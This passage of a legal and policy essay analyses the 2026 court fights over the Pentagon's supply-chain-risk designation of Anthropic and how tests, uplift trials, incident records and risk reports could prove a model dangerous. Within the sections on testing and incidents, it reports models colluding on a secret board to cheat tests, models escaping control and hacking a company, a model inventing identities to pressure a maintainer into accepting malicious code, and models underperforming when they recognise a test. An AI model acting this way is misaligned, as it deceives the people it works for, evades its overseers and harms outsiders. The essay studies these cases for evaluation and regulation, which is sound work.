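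Lin concluded that the assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" if the Pentagon had shown it the memorandum first. As with the misread percentage in WuXi's case, the designated company was best placed to notice the mistake. Anthropic already knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it could not have guessed that officials thought the company had a remote off switch.

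Notice would not have settled the government's remaining worry, that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by hiding a restriction or a flaw in it. Lin answered that this danger was not urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that nobody had shown the existing tests to be inadequate. She is right about the urgency, but her second answer depends on the government's failure to put such evidence in the record. It would be unwise to read it as a general finding that tests catch whatever a developer deliberately hides.

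### No reason to act first

The government denied that Anthropic had a protected interest, pointing out that the company's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave that growth little weight because her preliminary injunction of 26 March had suspended the measures by then. An official label of "adversary", together with exclusion from federal work, met the stigma-plus rule. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the measures, and the company estimated that they would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

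She then applied the Mathews test and the rule from *NCRI* and *Hesai*. The government had shown no specific need to act first, and it had not claimed that secrecy prevented it from sending Anthropic the memorandum. The chance to ask for reconsideration within thirty days came too late to cure this.

The rough formula *p* × *L* > *C* shows how much the government would have had to prove. Suppose the loss was $2 billion and a written exchange would have reduced the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points. The exchange would then have been worth $200 million, and the Pentagon would have had to explain why a week's delay would have cost the public more. A war might be such a reason. But the Pentagon had given itself up to six months to phase out Claude, and Anthropic argued in the D.C. Circuit that this contradicted the claim of danger, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's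 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The contradiction is only partial, because an agency can reasonably stop new installations of a product immediately but take time to remove the copies it already depends on.

### The statute and the missing steps

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not an open argument over a contract. The government said that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely. Lin found no evidence that it did, even with the deference courts owe to predictions about national security.

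The Pentagon had also skipped the internal checks that section 3252 provides in place of notice. In his papers, the Secretary stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he discussed none there or in his six identical letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael's office instead of from the intelligence under secretary. Michael explained that a reorganisation had moved this work to his office, but nobody had changed the regulation. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless.

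The order of events made the stated reasons look like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and the formal designation came on Tuesday. Until then, the record of a several-year relationship contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic.

Lin also cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a military that can't easily do without a supplier has more reason to worry about whether it can trust that supplier. Her stronger example is that the government was talking with Anthropic about using its new Mythos model for sensitive work.

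The government's argument about subcontractors was stronger. The Pentagon can cancel its own contract with Anthropic, but Claude may still reach it inside another company's product, and an exclusion order can prevent that. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with it. If the Pentagon had made the argument in March and explained why those rules were not enough, she would have found it harder to reject.

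### Retaliation for speech

Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for what it had said. A designation that satisfies its statute can still be unlawful on this ground, because the First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate against protected speech. Under the test Lin applied, a company has to show three things:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak;
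- the speech was a substantial motive for the action.

The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without that motive, not merely that it could have.

The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum listed the company's public statements among the reasons for the designation. Such evidence is not always enough, and Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which hostile remarks appeared only in talking points accompanying an executive order that had a legitimate basis in national security.

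The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. It said the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude. The government had also conceded, in effect, that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation, since it said it feared secret changes whatever the contract allowed.

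When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more freedom and weigh the speech against its need to do its work. This is known as *Pickering* balancing. Lin thought it did not apply, because a customer does not normally forbid its other suppliers to trade with a company it is in a dispute with. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the part of his announcement that imposed such a ban. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too.

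Almost every frontier provider comments publicly on AI policy, so almost any of them could make this claim after a designation. The claim would be much harder to win against an agency that kept its officials from insulting the company and wrote its technical assessment before announcing a decision.

Lin ordered stronger relief than the companies on the Chinese list have obtained from an appeals court. The government asked for remand without vacatur, but she refused because the courts in *NCRI* and *Hesai* had found only procedural errors, whereas this designation also exceeded the statute. The government had complied with her preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. She held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation cancelled, and she refused to delay the injunction even for a week. The Pentagon could still stop buying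 Claude by ordinary means. Lin ruled for the government on one claim about the President's powers, and for the agencies that had taken no final action.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses interim relief

Anthropic did much worse in Washington. On 11 March it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court refused on 8 April, although it said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply chain risk and an urgent interest.

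The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's purchases of AI during a war. They then expedited the case and heard argument within six weeks. The order did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, but it determined what happened in practice for months. Companies could trade with Anthropic and still work for the military, but the exclusion kept Claude out of the Pentagon work it covered, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

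The same three judges heard the argument on 19 May. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and that Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* that Judge Karen Henderson described the Pentagon's conduct as "spectacular overreach".

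### Why the exclusion survived

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk under section 4713.

They relied on how Anthropic builds Claude, rather than on any power to interfere with it later. The company trains the model to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution" of general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Anthropic admits that it builds in restrictions to stop the model from doing things the company doesn't want it to do. The court said these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed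 the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and gave them much less weight. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

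Both readings of the incidents are defensible. The incidents are poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to sabotage anything, but better evidence that a model with its own trained limits may refuse a request at a bad moment. An army can reasonably worry about that even if everyone at the supplier means well.

The majority therefore needed a definition of risk that doesn't depend on bad intentions. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the main passages in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Under his reading, risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". He also said that courts owe the Pentagon more deference when a question involves assessing national security.

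### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson's dissent was entirely about this definition. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Each side can find support in the wording. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where section 3252 has "adversary", which suggests it wanted the newer statute to reach further. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret such a phrase by the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than on what Congress said about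 the threats it had in mind.

Henderson's reading of this statute seems better. If a restriction that the supplier has disclosed counts as manipulation, most commercial software with a usage limit is a potential supply chain risk, and little constrains the Secretary except the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The majority's point about motive is still sensible as policy, because a system that fails during a battle is just as dangerous when its maker had good intentions. Congress could write that policy into the statute in clearer terms than "manipulate".

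### Notice after the decision

The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest it. Anthropic disputed how prompt this was. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it received notice on 4 March but did not get the full determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Four technology trade groups also told the court in a brief that the Pentagon had not followed the process the statute requires (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

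The later chance to respond ended on 3 June, when the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its position. The D.C. Circuit asked for more written argument and joined the two cases, so it was reviewing both the original designation and the Pentagon's decision to reaffirm it.

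Reconsideration has some value because the company can finally respond to the actual reasons. It has less value when the official deciding has already said publicly that the decision is final. In this case, it also came three months after the exclusion took effect, and customers could leave in the meantime.

The D.C. Circuit had decided *Hesai* five weeks earlier. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic sent the judges a letter about new authority the next day, and the government answered it a week later. One panel of the court cannot overrule another, so *Hesai* remains good law there. The two decisions are compatible if the Pentagon had a specific need to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. Section 4713 has an urgency clause, which the statute behind the Chinese list lacks. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse,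 2026) describes the Anthropic ruling as upholding an immediate exclusion on urgent national-security grounds.

But in summarising its holding, the majority pointed to the prompt notice and the fairness of the later procedure, and under *Hesai* neither would be enough without such a need. The protection *Hesai* gives suppliers therefore depends largely on how specific the need has to be. If it is enough that the country is at war and the product is important, the exception would cover most of what the Pentagon buys, and *Hesai* would protect few military suppliers in wartime.

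### A contract term or an opinion

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This reasoning makes sense for an ordinary purchase, where a buyer who needs a product without restrictions can turn down a seller who insists on them, even if the seller has moral reasons and explains them publicly.

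The refusal and the public explanation are hard to separate because they came together and Michael's memorandum relied on both. Lin concluded that the government had failed to separate them, while the D.C. Circuit thought the refusal explained the exclusion. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and an attempted boycott by private companies, neither of which looks much like a purchasing decision. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a procurement order, so the Pentagon's explanation fitted the action better.

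### What accounts for the different results

AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* attributed the courts' different early rulings partly to differences between the two statutes. That explanation fits the final holdings on statutory power well. A court could decide, without contradicting itself, that Anthropic is not an "adversary" trying to subvert a system but that its restrictions may allow "any person" to manipulate one.

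The difference between the statutes does not explain the disagreement over the constitutional claims, because the Fifth and First Amendments are the same under both. The different scope of the two cases explains part of the disagreement over speech. The June reconsideration explains less of the disagreement over notice than it might seem to, because Lin also considered a procedure that let Anthropic object after the designation. She held that it could not replace prior notice unless the government had a good reason to act first.

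The courts' remaining difference is mostly in how far they deferred to the Pentagon. Lin asked the government to support its fear with evidence about Anthropic, and rejected that fear when the government could not. The majority in Washington started from the Pentagon's responsibility for military systems and accepted uncertainty about Claude's behaviour as a reason to exclude it. In San Francisco, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models. That concession badly weakened a case based on Anthropic's special hostility, but it hardly affects the argument that the Pentagon may refuse any black-box model whose maker won't accept its terms.

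A provider may therefore have to overturn its designation under every statute the government has used. Anthropic overturned one designation completely, but the other still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

### A customer's complaint

Neither court considered whether Claude is dangerous to the public. The Pentagon objected that the model might refuse some tasks and that Anthropic had views about what it should refuse. The D.C. Circuit counted this kind of built-in refusal as evidence of risk, but a regulator worried about biological weapons would want it. In principle, one agency could exclude a model because of its safeguards while another designated it as dangerous because those safeguards were too weak.

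This limits how far either ruling can guide a law on dangerous models. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and a company can survive losing one customer, even a very large one. An agency that restricted sales to everyone would take much more from the provider and could not justify doing so by a buyer's freedom to choose its suppliers. Evidence about the provider's trustworthiness would also matter less. An army may care whether a supplier will cooperate in a crisis, but a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen does not depend on its maker's attitude toward the government.

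Lin's criticisms of the procedure apply more easily to public safety regulation. An official negotiating with a company should not also write the assessment of how dangerous it is. If the assessment depends on a technical claim about a model, the provider can check that claim in a few days, and a safety regulator needs any correction as much as a military buyer does.

### The pending appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the decision conflicts with the court's own precedents and with Lin's ruling. A week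 later former defence secretary Leon Panetta and other former national security officials urged the full court to take the case, as did a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive. The exclusion under section 4713 stays in force in the meantime.

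The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, and both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The D.C. Circuit has now ruled, but Lin's final judgment has made the appeal largely irrelevant, because a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one. To revive the section 3252 designation, the government would have to get the August judgment overturned.

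## How well tests can show that a model is dangerous

The Pentagon set out its whole case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. An agency that designates a model as a danger to the public will need evidence about the model itself. In late 2026 the agency could look at the amount of computing used in training, the model's behavior in tests, how much it helps novices in controlled trials, incidents in use, and the provider's own risk reports.

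Tests of a model's capabilities do not measure danger directly. A laboratory can find out whether a model can break into a network, but the harm also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold and how well the victims defend themselves. An agency and a provider could agree on a test result and still disagree about these other factors.

### Computing used in training

Training compute is the easiest evidence to collect, but it measures only indirectly what a model can do. The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations relies on the fact that bigger training runs have usually produced more capable models.

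The connection weakens as developers learn to get more out of each operation. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Anthropic was apparently getting more ability from each increase in compute.

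Suppose that the computing needed to train a model with some dangerous ability falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would first fall below the EU's threshold in 2029, at 3.7 × 10^24. Cheaper chips would also let more companies train harmless models above the threshold. As a fixed threshold ages, it therefore produces more missed designations (failures to designate a dangerous model) and more false ones. Lowering it would catch more dangerous models but also many more harmless ones.

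Running costs are falling too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a simulated 32-step network attack called The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that a long run of such a test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The cheapest model may not have been as good, but GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 on this attack. Open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. A provider could argue from this that designating its model would delay the danger by only seven months, and an agency could reply that a lot of software can be repaired in that time.

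### The hardest simulated network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the best recent example of a capability test, in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help.

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find, so a model had to discover a weakness that the builders did not know about.

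GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy twelve times in a row, which chance cannot explain. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing this. A provider in OpenAI's position would do better to dispute the test conditions, most of which AISI disclosed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes them in detail.

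| Condition | What the agency would argue | What the provider would argue |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use | Users find ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them | No ordinary customer gets this version |
| No security team was watching the network | Many organisations have nobody watching at night either | A live team might have noticed the attack and stopped it |
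| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start | Real attackers often have a foothold already, and the models still had no passwords | The test did not show that a model can get in from outside |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | A smaller network has fewer ways in | A larger one is harder to find a way through |

The setup error is the easiest of these to deal with. It limits the finding to what a model can do once it is inside, and an agency would lose little by saying so. If the agency wrote instead that the model "can break into a hardened company", a court might find that it had misstated the source, as one did with the Pentagon's report on WuXi. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

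The absence of defenders is a bigger gap, because it means AISI's result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. Nobody can settle that by reasoning, so the agency would have to commission another test or admit that it does not know.

How much the safeguards matter depends on what the statute covers. Testing the model without safeguards is right if the statute covers a model's capabilities, but the agency also has to test the safeguards if the statute covers the danger of the product on sale. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

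That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate alone does not show whether the public version is safe. An attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten wordings would get an answer 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and makes the model more cautious with users it considers risky. An attack also needs many answers in a row, so one refusal at the wrong moment might stop it.

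OpenAI might accept that the model has the capability and argue that the restrictions go too far, as Shvidler did in the British sanctions case. It had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own safety framework, and AISI considered its own results consistent with that rating. But if a self-rating can lead to designation, providers have a reason to rate their models lower.

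### Why a score can be too low

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A model's score depends on the instructions and tools testers give it, and a criminal group may spend months improving both.

The size of the allowance matters even for measuring trends. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier had been 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate assumed an allowance of 2.5 million tokens per task, and models with a larger allowance may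 complete longer tasks.

A model can also do worse on a test than it would for a customer because it recognises the test. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, and a model may learn during training that refusing or failing on dangerous-looking questions is rewarded. Testers can look for this by disguising the test as ordinary work, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a copy to do the task as well as it can, but none of these methods is certain to work.

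A test can show that a model is able to do something under the test conditions, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because the testers may simply have failed to get it to. Thesis9 quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a problem for a provider, which can never prove that its model lacks an ability. The fairest thing to ask for is a serious attempt to draw the ability out, with a record of the time, tools and prompting used. If the agency considers the attempt inadequate, it then has to explain what a better one would have done differently.

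### Why a score can be too high

The most common reason is that the test is easier than the real task. Early hacking tests were mostly "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model looks for a hidden string of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI moved to simulated networks because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and provided little information about defenders.

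Tests also become less reliable as they age. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the difference may be that the model had read about the older flaws during training. An agency that cited only the first score would overstate the model's ability to exploit flaws that nobody has written about yet. The second score is still serious, because many organisations take longer than three months to install fixes.

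Models sometimes cheat on tests. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be answering questions about cybersecurity set up a secret message board and swapped notes on how to cheat. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure. It is some evidence that the models will ignore instructions, but that is a different danger, and the agency would have to notify the provider of it as a separate ground.

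A second laboratory can correct some of these mistakes. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra partly on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Astra's higher scores support AISI's finding of a large jump in ability, but a provider could fairly argue from the "Elite" result that expert attackers have little to gain.

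### Trials with novices

Nobody can test whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons by carrying out a real attack. AISI has studied more than thirty frontier systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology, but a model that answers exam questions well may still be of no use to someone without laboratory experience.

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by running an uplift study. They recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and set both groups a harmless task that needs skills similar to those for a dangerous one. Experts then grade the work without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the two groups' results is the uplift.

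The results are often hard to interpret because few people succeed. In a hypothetical trial with fifty people in each group, five succeed with the internet and nine with the model. The provider would point out that the difference of 8 percentage points is not statistically significant, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.5 points lower with the model to 21.5 points higher. The agency would point out that the success rate nearly doubled. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group, and the provider might replace the model before they finished.

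The parties could also argue about the comparison group. If the novices without the model may use last year's open-weight models, the measured uplift will be smaller. That is the right comparison for deciding what one more model adds, but it lets each provider say that its own contribution is small while the total danger grows. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than someone who really wants a weapon, which would make the model look safer than it is, or at least the novices look less capable. The harmless task leaves out some of the hardest steps, such as obtaining the pathogen, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

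A cheaper method is to ask experts to read the model's answers and judge how useful they would be. Experts are good at finding mistakes in a protocol but less reliable at guessing what would confuse a beginner, because they have forgotten what they once had to learn.

### Incidents

Records of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they come late and are incomplete. According to the Post, OpenAI's staff did not notice the cheating for weeks. In July the company disclosed that some of its models had escaped its control and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Within days, others were questioning its account (Wilkins, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, 2026). An agency that designated a model that week would have relied largely on the provider's disputed account.

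An incident count is also hard to use without a count of how often nothing happened. AISI gave both figures for a hacking challenge that went wrong in July 2026. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

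The overall rate of 8 per cent does not describe any one model. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the incidents and GPT-5.6 Sol for some, so an agency would need the number of runs for each model to calculate its rate. Both providers could add that they do not sell the models in the configurations AISI used. AISI itself asked for caution in interpreting the incident.

A provider that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so if the agency only counts reports, it will tend to designate the most honest companies. The absence of incidents also provides almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in ten years.

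### The provider's own risk reports

A provider knows more about its model than anyone else, and it chooses what to publish. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

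METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because later tests and the lack of any reports of automated research supported it. A bad argument that a model is safe therefore does not prove that the model is dangerous. An agency that found a similar mistake would have good reason to disregard the report, but it would still need other evidence to designate the model.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

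The public sentence was accurate, and the private report did describe the estimate as more likely too high than too low. But anyone who read only that sentence would have thought the company was further from two than it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

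### When the company holds the secret evidence

For METR's November assessment of Anthropic, its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

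An agency would quote the figure of 1.9. Anthropic could answer that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. To decide between these figures, a judge would want to see what else METR relied on. But METR explains in a notice at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of progress in algorithms, but could not report what that evidence showed. It also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

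In the terrorist and sanctions cases, the government held secret evidence that the designated party could not answer. Here the company has the evidence and the agency may not, which threatens the accuracy of the decision rather than the company's right to a fair hearing. If an agency designated a model based on METR's conclusions, the provider could complain that the record contained no data to support them, even though the provider itself had removed the data. A court should give that complaint little weight. Zalando lost its dispute over user numbers because it could not supply records that only it could have kept, and a company that withholds records it has deserves less sympathy than Zalando.

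Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster, which would add to the danger METR was studying. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from an agency with secure offices or a judge who reads them under seal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

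A legal power to demand evidence would also make the evaluator less dependent on the developer. METR was working at Anthropic's invitation. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this.

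Company secrecy does not always matter so much. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy seems to matter most when the evidence of danger also shows how to build better models.

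Faster research is not a harm in itself. After *MetLife*, even an agency with the full data would have to explain how faster research leads to a danger that the statute names.

### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and that a test is 90 per cent accurate for dangerous and safe models alike. The test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous.

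A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Of the 9 dangerous models flagged the first time, it flags 8.1 on average, and of the 9 safe ones it flags 0.9. The chance that a model flagged twice is dangerous is 8.1 / (8.1 + 0.9), or 90 per cent. The same calculation in odds is

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of a flag if dangerous / chance of a flag if safe)

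so the odds go from 1 to 9, to 1 to 1, to 9 to 1. The improvement has a price. If the agency designates only models that fail both tests, it misses 1.9 of the 10 dangerous ones on average, compared with 1 before.

If the second test has the same flaw as the first, it flags the same 18 models again, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous stays at 50 per cent. Real tests usually share some of their errors. If a shared flaw causes three of the nine false alarms and the other errors are independent, the second test flags on average 8.1 dangerous models and 3.6 safe ones, and the chance rises to 69 per cent.

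Two test reports may be worth little more than one if the same error could affect both. For example, if a provider gave two laboratories the same faulty version of a model, both sets of results would be wrong in the same way. AISI's network and Irregular's challenges are different tests by different people, so AISI's setup error could not have affected Irregular's results. A provider contesting a designation should look for common causes of error, and an agency should choose a second test that could fail for different reasons.

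The chance that a flagged model is dangerous depends as much on the share of dangerous models in the group tested as on the quality of the test. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, a model flagged once has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the agency first uses a training-compute threshold to select a group in which 30 of 100 are dangerous, that chance rises to 79 per cent. Training compute is best used to select models for testing, because it is weak proof against any particular model but can make every later test more informative.

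In practice, nobody knows the true values of figures like the 90 per cent or the 10 in 100. Doctors measure a medical test's error rate by comparing its results with diagnoses confirmed later, but there is no comparable set of models known to be dangerous. The agency has to estimate these figures, and the provider is entitled to dispute the estimates.

### How sure the agency should be

The chance at which an agency ought to designate depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false designation and *M* the cost of a missed one. If the agency designates, its expected cost from error is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does not, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Designation is the better choice when

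*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*F* includes losses to customers as well as to the provider. *M* should include only the harm that designation would have prevented, so it is small if copies of the weights are already widespread. *M* must also account for how likely anyone is to misuse the model, so the question of likelihood that FSOC and MetLife argued over affects the size of *M* here.

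The formula gives rough equivalents for the standards of proof that lawyers use. Courts do not attach exact numbers to these phrases.

| Relative cost of the mistakes | Designate above | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| A false designation is nine times as costly | 90% | Beyond reasonable doubt, in criminal trials |
| A false designation is three times as costly | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence, in some American civil cases |
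| The costs are equal | 50% | Balance of probabilities, in most civil cases |
| A missed designation is nine times as costly | 10% | Reasonable grounds to suspect, in British sanctions law |

Evidence that justifies a duty to test a model may not justify banning it. If a false designation costs $500 million and a missed one costs $4.5 billion, the agency should designate a model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10 per cent. A single flag that puts the probability at 50 per cent is then more than enough. If the designation is a sales ban that would cost $4.5 billion when wrong, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. One flag only reaches that threshold, so the agency should wait for a second, independent test unless the delay would be very costly.

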